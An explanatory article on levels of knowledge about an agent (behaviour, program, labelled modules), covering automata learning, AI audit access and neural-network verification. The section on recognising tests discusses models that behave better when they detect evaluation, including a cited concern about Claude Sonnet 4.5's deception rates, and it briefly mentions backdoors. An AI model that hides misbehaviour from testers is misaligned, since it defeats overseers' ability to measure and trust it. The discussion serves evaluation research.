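# Levels of Access to an Agent: What Behaviour, Code and Labels Reveal About One Another

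## What are the levels of access to an agent?

In artificial intelligence and its philosophy, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, people, robot vacuum cleaners and even thermostats are agents. Knowing an agent can mean knowing what it does, the procedure by which it does it, or what the parts of that procedure stand for. Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A neighbour may predict a person's morning routine to the minute without knowing what goes on in that person's brain. Similarly, an engineer may have access to every number inside a modern AI system and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

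The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong named these kinds of knowledge in a 2020 blog post, *Learning human preferences*. His larger aim was to infer what people want from evidence about them, but the scheme applies to any agent. The lowest level is knowledge of the agent's policy, the full map from its inputs to its outputs. Someone who has the policy can predict what the agent will do in any circumstances, and Armstrong calls this black-box knowledge. The next level, white-box knowledge, is knowing which modules the agent's algorithm contains, how they connect and what each one computes. The highest level, structured white-box knowledge (Armstrong's own term), adds tags to the algorithm, which are labels such as "belief", "preference" or "action selector" that give the meaning of a module.

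### A thermostat at three levels

Take a thermostat that reads whole degrees from 18 to 24 and turns the heater on below 21. It has no memory, so its policy is a table with seven entries.

| Reading (°C) | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |

The table for an agent with memory is bigger because it has an entry for every possible history of inputs. If this thermostat's response depended on its last ten readings, the table would have 7¹⁰ entries, or about 282 million.

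Here is one program with the seven-entry policy (there are many others), where an output of 1 turns the heater on:

```
m1 = input()
m2 = 21
m3 = m2 - m1
if m3 > 0: output(1)
else:      output(0)
```

Names such as m1 and m2 are deliberately uninformative. A reader commenting on the post described the scheme in programming terms, and Armstrong accepted the description. With black-box access, an observer has an unreadable binary file and can only test it. With white-box access, the observer has the source code and can run it step by step, but random strings have replaced all the variable and function names. The tagged version restores well-chosen names. For the thermostat, the tags might label m1 as its belief about the room's temperature, m2 as its preference, and the subtraction and the test that follows as its action selector.

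People have long argued about whether a thermostat has beliefs at all. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what one knows about its state. The tags above require no more than that. They are easy to attach but harder to defend against a rival set of tags for the same five lines.

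### Access and knowledge

Access is what an investigator can do to the agent, and knowledge is what she can say about it afterwards. A heating engineer who has just unpacked a new thermostat has full access to it but no knowledge of it yet, while someone who has read the manual but never seen the device has some knowledge and no access.

Black-box access is the ability only to give the agent inputs and observe its outputs. It is full if the investigator can try any input and partial if she sees only some of the behaviour. White-box access is the ability to read and run everything inside the agent. Structured white-box access means having the whole diagram with its labels. At this level, access is harder to distinguish from knowledge, because the investigator can't find the labels by looking inside the agent, so someone has to supply them. The programmer is an obvious candidate, but as Armstrong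 notes in the comments, a different labelling from the programmer's might be clearer or more useful.

His principle is that "complete access at one level gives complete knowledge at that level." Anyone who can run the agent on every input can, at least in principle, write down the whole policy. This takes seven queries for the thermostat, but may be impossible in practice for larger agents. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that AI systems accept so many possible inputs that querying alone cannot give a complete understanding of one.

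The principle is still useful because it sets aside the cases that pose no theoretical puzzle. Two problems remain. One is inferring a higher level from a lower one (the program from the policy, or the tags from the program). The other is inferring the whole of any level from a part of it. In practice, an investigator often faces both at once.

The thermostat example shows the second kind of problem. Suppose a lodger has seen the heater on at 18 and 20 degrees and off at 23. The heater could be on or off at each of the other four readings, so 2⁴ = 16 policy tables fit what she has seen. If she assumes that the thermostat has a single cut-off in whole degrees, with the heater on below it and off otherwise, only three tables remain (cut-offs at 21, 22 and 23). She ruled out the other 13 with an assumption that did not come from her observations of the heater.

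Engineers meet the same thing in system identification, the field that builds models of systems from measured inputs and outputs, and which Armstrong credits as the inspiration for his scheme. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, compare two cases. If a system's output is a linear function of its last two inputs,

$$\hat{y}(t) = a_1 u(t-1) + a_2 u(t-2),$$

then a few measurements settle the two constants and with them the system's response to everything else. If the output may be any nonlinear function of those inputs, the measurements tell the engineer nothing about the function outside the region they cover.

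People have a slightly odd mixture of access to one another. They observe some of each other's behaviour, and their theory of mind supplies tags, but they don't see the algorithm in between. In Armstrong's example, someone who freezes on stage is probably full of fear.

### What neural networks change

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which fit the scheme less neatly than the thermostat's program does. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, usually after a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero. An automatic training process finds the weights (including the constants), rather than a person writing them by hand. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the units produce for a particular input, so they change with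 the input while the weights stay fixed. A gradient is the rate at which the output, or some score of the output, changes as a weight, an activation or the input changes. Training uses gradients to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score.

Here is a network with two inner units that has exactly the thermostat's policy, where x is the reading:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 21 - x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 20 - x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

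The heater is on when y is 1 and off when y is 0. The weights are six numbers: −1 and 21 for the first unit, −1 and 20 for the second, and 1 and −1 for the output. Training would be unlikely to produce numbers this neat. At a reading of 19, the activations are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so y = 1. The gradient of y with respect to the 21 is 1 at that reading, so raising the 21 to 21.1 raises y to 1.1.

An investigator with white-box access can read all six numbers, run the network and stop it halfway. She can see that it subtracts the reading from 21 and from 20, replaces negative results with zero, and then subtracts the second result from the first. No step compares the reading with a set temperature. She has to infer the comparison by noticing that as the temperature falls below 20 degrees, the two units grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1, and that from 21 degrees upwards both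 are zero. This inference is small here, but not in a network with billions of weights.

Armstrong's scheme leaves out this step. On his account, someone who can follow the agent's internal structure thereby knows its algorithm, which seems fair for source code that comes in modules. For neural networks, it seems better to distinguish white-box access from white-box knowledge, because getting from one to the other requires an inference. A network's arithmetic is, strictly speaking, an algorithm, but for a large network it amounts to a list of billions of multiplications, and Armstrong wanted "a detailed understanding of the internals of the various modules". Mechanistic interpretability research attempts the inference from access to knowledge by trying to recover the algorithm a network runs from its weights and activations.

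Papers on AI auditing, the structured outside inspection of AI systems, tend to define white-box access by what the auditor can reach. Casper and colleagues define it as full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead ranks forms of access by how close they bring an auditor, leaving resources aside, to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. By that measure, the six numbers give nearly complete access, because anyone who has them can build a second thermostat that matches the first at every reading. But that person could do so without noticing the cut-off, so the ability to copy an agent is poor evidence of understanding it.

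### Grey boxes

In one post, Armstrong uses "grey-box" both for access somewhere between black-box and white-box and for a method in which the investigator picks a class of models in advance, then narrows it with data about behaviour. Each sense has its own literature, and work on AI forensics has since added a third sense.

In system identification the colours describe the model, whatever access the engineer had. Pan and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*, give the usual division. A white-box model aims to express the internal mechanism explicitly. A black-box model captures the relation between input and output for the sake of prediction or control. A grey-box model assumes part of the mechanism and leaves some components or parameters for the data to settle. Schoukens and Ljung have a whole palette, from "snow-white" to "pit-black". Their off-white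 model, for which they give grey-box as another name, is a physical model containing one or more constants θ of unknown value. The engineer picks the value whose predictions lie closest to the measurements:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} \left( y(t) - \hat{y}(t \mid \theta) \right)^2$$

The lodger had a model of this kind, with the cut-off temperature as θ. Three whole-degree values of θ fit her three observations with zero error, and she never opened the casing. Schoukens and Ljung warn that any flaw in the assumed physics may distort the estimates of the constants. For example, many real thermostats switch on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. If a model with a single cut-off is fitted to such a thermostat, the estimated value may well correspond to nothing inside it.

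Usage varies even within this field. Schoukens and Ljung use "snow-white" for a model built from first principles, without identification from data. Pan and Bölcskei apply "white-box" to some methods that search for explicit equations directly in the data. Schoukens and Ljung seem to sort models by what the engineer knew beforehand, and Pan and Bölcskei seem to sort them by what the finished model looks like.

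In AI auditing, the colours describe access. Casper and colleagues, following the literature on security and software testing, call access grey-box when the auditor has a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities from which the system samples its output. An auditor who could watch only m3 inside the thermostat's program would have grey-box access. Grey-box access comes in many degrees. The one closest to white-box, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box", lets the auditor run any process on the system indirectly but not copy its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the same definition of grey-box but draw the line elsewhere. They list fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for an evaluator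 who can also specify the loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box, although the grey-box column of their comparison represents only one common form of grey-box access.

The forensic sense of "grey-box" differs more. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is written for people who investigate after something has gone wrong. Its grey-box investigator has the records of a deployment (logs, prompts, the documents the system could consult, and traces of the tools it used) but cannot see the model's internals. The typical case is a company that runs another firm's model. In the paper's worked example, an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with the prompts and stored documents, and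 it can replay events on the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. In the thermostat example, the equivalent investigator is a landlord who has last winter's record of readings and switching times.

Casper and colleagues have a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about how a system came to be and how its owner deploys it. Charnock and colleagues also keep such things apart, under the heading of model information. So the same item can land in quite different places:

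| What the investigator holds | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited view of activations | grey-box | grey-box | white-box |
| Training data | outside-the-box | model information | white-box |
| Deployment details, such as the standing instructions in a system prompt | outside-the-box | model information | grey-box |

In Armstrong's terms, the landlord and the lodger both have partial black-box access. The landlord also has some paperwork, and the lodger has a modelling assumption. (Armstrong uses "structural assumption" one level up, for a premise about what beliefs or preferences are like.) Grey-box access then most naturally means what the auditors have, which is access to some of the internals but not all.

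### Marr, Newell and the word "higher"

In Armstrong's order, a higher level is roughly one that takes an investigator more inference to reach from behaviour. The lowest level is the function from inputs to outputs. Readers from cognitive science may expect behaviour at the top instead, because the vision researcher David Marr put this function in the highest of his three levels for analysing an information-processing system. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe Marr's levels in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and the steps that transform them, and the implementational level covers the physical parts, such as neurons. The algorithm is in the middle of both schemes.

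Marr's top level also includes more than a policy. It covers both what a system computes and why, but Bechtel and Shagrir complain that most commentators have attended only to the "what". On their reading, answering the "why" requires investigating the environment. Their example is a group of brain cells that turns signals for the eye's velocity into signals for its position. The cells compute an integral because position is the integral of velocity. For the thermostat, the "why" would include the facts that rooms lose heat and that heaters warm them, neither of which is in the seven-entry table. The top level can also include what signals mean. Marr's specification of an adding machine at this level includes the fact that its inputs and outputs represent numbers, and a fact of that sort would be a tag in Armstrong's scheme.

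Marr's lower levels help with the difficulty about neural networks. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, the algorithmic level adds to an inventory of parts their organisation, meaning patterns that produce the same result across a wide range of implementations. "Compare the reading with 21" is arguably the pattern that the five-line program and the two-unit network share, and the investigator with the six weights had to work it out. An earlier version of Marr's scheme fits networks more closely. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four levels, and it distinguishes the algorithm from the algorithm as "committed to particular mechanisms". A network's weights look a good deal like the committed version.

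Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an order that runs in the same direction as Armstrong's. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) starts from the standard levels of description of a computer, which go from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to the program, and adds one more directly above the program. The levels are ordered so that each can be built out of the one below. A system at the knowledge level has goals, knowledge and a body that can act, and it obeys one main law: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell presented this as an approximation and did not guarantee how much of a system's behaviour it would cover.

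Both schemes place goals above programs. But Newell's agent has almost no internal structure, and he designed the knowledge level so that we can predict what an agent does without knowing about its internals. A knowledge-level description attributes to the thermostat the goal of having the room at 21 degrees or more, and the knowledge that the room is at 19 and that the heater will warm it. We can therefore predict that it will turn the heater on, and the prediction is the same whether the thermostat runs on five lines of code or two artificial neurons.

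This raises a doubt about tags, because Armstrong's tags attach to modules, whereas Newell's goals belong to the agent as a whole. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar point, suggesting that preferences may be a function of the agent's many parameters that only observers compute, and that no part of the algorithm corresponds to them. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way people try to interpret the agent, but thought they might still prove to be a natural way once someone had worked on defining them. If the commenter is right, an investigator could have the whole program and a correct account of the agent's goals, and still find no part of the program to label with those goals.

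## How much can be learned by querying an agent?

Armstrong's principle that full access gives full knowledge holds easily for the thermostat, whose table has seven entries. It is harder to apply to an agent with memory, because input histories can be arbitrarily long and an investigator can never test them all. After any finite number of queries, infinitely many machines still fit the answers. If her longest test had a thousand inputs, one of those machines changes its behaviour at input 1,001, another at input 1,002, and so on. The principle therefore needs either unlimited queries or an assumed limit on the agent's complexity, such as a maximum number of internal states. If two deterministic machines with at most n states each differ at all, they give different outputs after some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs, so trying every sequence up to that length identifies the policy. However,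 the number of such sequences grows exponentially with n.

### The combination lock

A machine with 26 keys and one light might turn the light on only after one secret eight-letter word. There are 26⁸ possible words, or about 2.1 × 10¹¹, so a tester who tries a thousand a second would need more than six years to test them all. An alphabet of k symbols gives kⁿ words of length n.

No order of testing avoids this in the worst case. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves it for binary words by imagining an adversary who has not yet chosen the secret. The adversary lists all the words, answers "no" to each trial, and crosses off the word that the tester tried. While at least two words remain, any of them could still be the secret. Each trial removes at most one word and doesn't show whether the tester is getting closer, so she may need 2ⁿ − 1 trials. The same argument gives kⁿ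 − 1 for an alphabet of k letters. If someone had picked the secret at random beforehand, she would need about half as many trials on average.

The lock needs only ten states: nine to record how many letters have been right so far (from none to eight), and one for sequences that have gone wrong. So testing may not reveal what a machine does, even if the machine is small. Blum, in *Learning finite state environments*, expresses the tester's worry as "How do we know there isn't something else out there?" Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, point out that a tester can't even efficiently distinguish a lock from a machine with a single state whose output never changes.

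Someone with the program may be able to find the word simply by reading the code. A neural network can have a similar feature called a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

### When a question changes the agent

The tester in the lock example could start each word afresh, an ability known as a reset that is easy to take for granted. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. In what is now called a Moore machine, the output depends only on the current state, and each input moves the machine to a new state. Moore concluded, among other things, that an experiment can destroy the information it was meant to obtain.

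A machine with four states, two buttons and a light is enough to show how.

| State | Light | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose an investigator has this whole table, finds the machine with its light off, and wants to know whether it is in state A, B or C. If she presses button 0 and the light comes on, the machine was in A or C, but it is now in D either way, so she cannot learn which from any later experiment. If she presses button 1 first and the light stays off, the machine was in A or B and is now in C, so she has the same problem. For any two of the states there is an experiment that distinguishes them, but no single experiment distinguishes all three, because the first press may merge the two states she still needs to separate. If she could reset the machine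 to the state in which she found it, she could try both buttons and identify that state.

Although she can no longer find out which state the machine started in, she always knows its current state after pressing button 0. If the light was on before the press, the machine is now in B. If the light was off, the machine is now in D if the light came on and in A if it didn't. Computer scientists call such an input a homing sequence, and it can partly replace a reset. Whenever the same homing sequence produces the same outputs, the investigator knows that the machine is back in the same state. Rivest and Schapire (1994) developed methods for learning a machine from one continuous experiment with no reset. Their methods work especially well on permutation automata, in which an input never sends two different states to the same next state, so Moore's difficulty can't arise.

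A language model is usually easy to reset, because a new conversation starts from the same weights and an empty history. If the model can edit files or send messages, the tester also has to restore its surroundings. People can't be reset, so an interviewer who repeats a question is asking someone who has already heard it.

### What makes learning efficient

Resets don't help with the combination lock, but Angluin (1987) showed in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* that a teacher who supplies counterexamples would. Her algorithm, L\*, learns a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states, like the ones above) by asking two kinds of question. A membership query is an ordinary test, in which the learner enters a sequence and looks at the output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine to the teacher. If the model is wrong,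 the teacher gives a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the machine disagree.

The learner keeps a list of sequences that lead to different states, and a list of continuations for telling states apart. If two sequences give the same outputs after every continuation on the list, she provisionally treats them as leading to the same state. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through an example with two inputs, a and b, where the output is positive whenever the number of b's so far leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. Input a makes no difference. In terms of a light, the run goes as follows:

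1. The light is off at the start, after a and after b. The learner proposes a model with one state, in which the light never comes on. The teacher gives the counterexample bbb.
2. She compares the model with the machine along that sequence. The continuation bb turns the light on after one b but not from the start, so these must be different states. Her new model has two states, but its light still never comes on, and the teacher gives bbb again.
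3. The same comparison now shows that bb leads to another new state. Ordinary tests then reveal that bbb leads to a fourth, and the teacher accepts the resulting model.

Her final table has a different row for each state:

| Sequence so far | Light now | Light after b | Light after bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| bb | off | on | off |
| bbb | on | off | off |

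The version of the algorithm in the notes uses binary search to analyse counterexamples. For a machine with m states and k possible inputs, it needs at most m equivalence queries and about

$$m^2(1+k) + m\log_2 \ell$$

membership queries, where ℓ is the length of the longest counterexample. For the eight-letter lock, with ten states and 26 letters, that is roughly 2,730 tests if the counterexamples have eight letters. Without a teacher, it could take 209 billion.

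This result depends on what the teacher contributes. The learner's first model of the lock is a machine whose light never comes on. This model is wrong only on the secret word, so the teacher has to reveal that word as the counterexample. If the teacher answers only "yes" or "no", Angluin proves in the 1988 paper that the exponential lower bound returns. Equivalence queries without membership queries aren't enough for efficient learning either.

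Other sources of information can replace the teacher, but each must supply some of what is missing. Schapire and Tsang (2003), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, show that membership queries suffice if the learner already has a set of continuations that distinguishes every pair of states. An engineer might get such a set from an earlier version of the same software. For the lock, the set would have to include the secret word, because no other continuation distinguishes the starting state from the state for sequences that have gone wrong.

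Ron and Rubinfeld replace the teacher with an assumption about how easy the machine is to explore. A machine's cover time is the number of steps a random walk needs to have at least an even chance of visiting every state, wherever it starts. Given an upper bound on the cover time, their algorithm learns the machine exactly with high probability and without a reset, and it is efficient if the cover time is not too large. Like the lodger's assumption that the thermostat had a single cut-off, the bound can't come from the queries. The learner can't efficiently tell a one-state machine, which has a cover time of 1, from a lock, which has an exponentially large one.

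Blum suggests a more practical arrangement, in which the learner uses her model to make predictions and treats every mistake as a counterexample. The learner then makes at most as many mistakes as there are states. This guarantee is excellent if mistakes do little harm. But if the secret word makes the machine do something disastrous, the learner gets her counterexample only when the disaster happens.

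### What a million clean trials show

Random testing can also replace the teacher if the investigator accepts a model that is probably nearly right. Angluin's 1988 paper substitutes a batch of random inputs for each equivalence query. If the model agrees with the machine on all of them, the learner accepts the model. The same reasoning applies when an investigator only wants to know how often an agent fails.

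Suppose that the agent fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and that the tester draws N inputs independently from the same distribution. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − ε)ᴺ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, she solves

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After N clean trials, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. This means that if the rate were any higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/N, since that would depend on how plausible she found various rates beforehand.

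A million trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. An agent that fails once in a million uses has a 37% chance of passing a million trials, and it would fail about a thousand times on average in a billion uses. The tester would need about three billion trials without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses.

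The combination lock easily passes this kind of test, since a billion random eight-letter words have less than a 0.5% chance of including the secret one. Statistically, "the light never comes on" is an excellent model of the lock, because it is wrong about only one word in 209 billion. Angluin shows that the number of random examples needed to approximately learn a secret binary word grows only linearly with the word's length, whereas learning it exactly can take exponentially many queries. Approximate learning is easier because a model can miss the word and still count as accurate if the word rarely comes up. But that model will be wrong whenever someone who knows the word types it.

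More generally, the bound applies only to the distribution from which the test inputs came. Suppose an agent fails on every message in a certain dialect, which accounts for one in ten million test messages but one in a thousand real ones. The agent has about a 90% chance of passing a million trials. A tester who sees it pass would be right that the failure rate on her test distribution is below three in a million, but in a billion real uses the agent would fail about a million times.

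### When an agent can recognise a test

A mismatch like this is usually an accident, and a tester can reduce it by collecting more realistic inputs. It is more troublesome when the agent's behaviour depends on whether the input looks like a test. For example, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers call a language model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the behaviour that testers want to find is rare in the laboratory and may be common outside it.

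Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen test is rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5. Models released since then may well do better. Because the experiment asked the models directly, it doesn't show how often they notice tests without prompting or change their behaviour as a result.

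That second question matters for interpreting good results. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised the concern that evaluation awareness may have contributed to the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. We would expect low rates from an honest model, but also from one that deceives people only when it doesn't think it is being tested.

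A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose that a model fails at rate p when it takes a situation to be real, and never fails when it recognises a test. Suppose also that it recognises a fraction r of tests and never mistakes real use for a test. Its failure rate under test is then (1 − r)p, and N clean trials give the bound

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{(1-r)N}.$$

If the model recognises 99% of tests, a million clean trials bound p at about three in 10,000, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses instead of 3,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials gives a bound. The tester also needs to know r to use the formula, and r is hard to estimate from behaviour if the model can hide that it has recognised a test. This is one reason auditors want to look inside the model.

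## Does knowing an agent's program tell us how it will behave?

Anyone who has an agent's program can run it, so white-box access includes black-box access. They can also copy the agent, reset it and test it in private. To learn what it does with one input, they only have to run it on that input. But each run shows only one entry of the policy, while a claim such as "this assistant never reveals the password" covers every entry. If there are too many inputs to try, as with the combination lock, they have to reason about the program's text to check the claim.

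### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. This result is known as Rice's theorem. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. It is behavioural if it depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. "Turns the heater on at 19 degrees" is behavioural, because two programs with the same policy either both have the property or both lack it. "Contains an if-statement" is not, because the thermostat's policy can run on code with an if-statement or on a neural network without one.

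The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone has a perfect checker for the property "reveals the password on some input". Take any program F, any input x, and a program called leaky that does reveal the password. Then write a new program:

```
def combined(u):
    F(x)              # run F on x and ignore the result
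    return leaky(u)
```

If F stops on x, the new program then behaves exactly like leaky; otherwise it runs forever and reveals nothing. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore tell us whether F stops on x, for any F and x. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for any other non-trivial behavioural property, with leaky replaced by a program that differs in that property from one that runs forever with no output.

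The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the thermostat's five lines, which are easy to reason about. It also allows checkers that sometimes return "unknown".

The theorem also does not apply directly to a neural network of fixed size. Its proof relies on programs that may run forever, but a network with a fixed number of layers stops after the same number of steps on every input. If its inputs also have limited length and precision, there are finitely many of them, and an investigator could in principle try them all. The theorem becomes relevant again if a developer runs the network in a loop and lets it write to files, because with no limit on time or memory, such an agent can be as general as any other program.

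### Proving things about a fixed network

For a fixed network, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, like the two in the thermostat network. Each ReLU is either on (passing a positive number) or off. For any one pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks a given rule. But m units have up to 2ᵐ patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

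Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also give fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

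A small network can encode such a puzzle. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For the condition above, include the unit max(0, b − a − c), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. To discourage values between 0 and 1, add the term a − max(0, 2a − 1) for a, and similar terms for the other variables. This term is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The output is the sum of all these pieces:

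$$y = \sum_{\text{conditions}} \max(0,\ b - a - c) \;+ \sum_{\text{variables}} \big(a - \max(0,\ 2a - 1)\big)$$

No piece can be negative, so y can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether any ReLU network's output can reach zero would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier. Katz and colleagues also built a solver and tried it on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could.

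The thermostat network shows how later verifiers work. Suppose that a better sensor reports fractions of a degree, and that an engineer wants to prove that y = h₁ − h₂ never exceeds 1 for readings from 18 to 24. If she works out the range of each unit separately, she finds that h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y lies between −2 and 3. This is correct but too loose to be useful, because it allows for h₁ = 3 together with h₂ = 0, and no reading produces both. She does better if she writes each unit as a formula in the reading x and splits the range where a unit switches off:

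| Readings | Units that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | both | (21 − x) − (20 − x) = 1 |
| 20 to 21 | the first | 21 − x, between 1 and 0 |
| 21 to 24 | neither | 0 |

Three cases cover infinitely many readings and prove the claim. They also show that at 20.5 degrees, a reading missing from the original table, the output is 0.5, which means neither on nor off.

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes such bounds quickly and splits the problem into cases. It won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for these tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, and another uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Each problem has a time limit, and the limits for a whole benchmark may total at most six hours. A correct answer earns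 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it, which the organisers check by running the network. The previous year's contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

A verifier may prove less about a large network than the network's size suggests. A typical problem is to determine whether any change to one image's pixels below a small threshold can alter its classification. A proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost identical, and the proof doesn't apply to a different photograph. The property also has to be a formula about inputs and outputs, which is easy to write for "the label stays the same" but not for "the assistant doesn't deceive the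 user".

It can also be unclear which program a proof describes. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which the software adds numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to the boundary of a property may count as a counterexample under one implementation and not under another. For 2026 the organisers fixed a reference version of the software, which makes the verdicts reproducible but does not guarantee that they hold on every machine that runs the network. In such borderline cases, an investigator who has all the weights still needs to know which software and hardware will run them.

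### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove something about a network's behaviour on all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, so the researchers could test the models on every one. On average, the models answered 99.92% of them correctly.

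Running the network on every possible input proves how it behaves. This proof is long but requires no understanding of the network. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues first worked out the algorithm from the weights. A transformer's attention component computes a weighted average over the items in a sequence. In these models, each number received about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so the largest usually dominated the average. The model then copied whatever it had attended to. The order of the four numbers hardly mattered.

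This knowledge lets a proof cover many sequences at once. For example, the investigators showed that the model must get the sequence 50, 12, 31, 7 right if it gets a set of simpler sequences right, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. Each has the same maximum, the same final number and at most one other value. Attention mixes the contributions of the numbers in a sequence, so if neither 12 nor 31 alone could cause an error, a mixture of the two can't either. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Because order hardly matters, the proof can also assume the least favourable order in each case, which weakens the result only slightly.

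Still shorter proofs handle parts of the network separately, instead of checking every combination of three values, and assume the worst case for whatever they leave out. The operation counts below cover the arithmetic needed to compute the guarantee, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
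| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Shorter proof, with better handling of sums | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation of the exhaustive one, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The next step cuts computation by a further factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The lower guarantees don't mean that the models became less accurate. When the guarantee is 70.2%, the model may well be right on the other 29.8% of sequences, but the proof can't establish it.

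The last two rows differ because the proof bounds a sum differently in each. Suppose one quantity depends on x and y, and another depends mostly on y but slightly on z. If we minimize each quantity separately, we may use two different values of y, which could never occur together. The better method relies on already knowing that y is the variable that matters. It moves the average effect of y from the second quantity into the first, so that only the small remainder is bounded separately.

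Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantees tended to be tighter for models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely, even among proofs of the same type. The 2025 paper *Evaluating Explanations* therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations of a network. It argues that the tightness of the guarantee tests an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof tests its simplicity. This seems a fair use of the method, though a poor guarantee may also come from a clumsy proof based on a good explanation.

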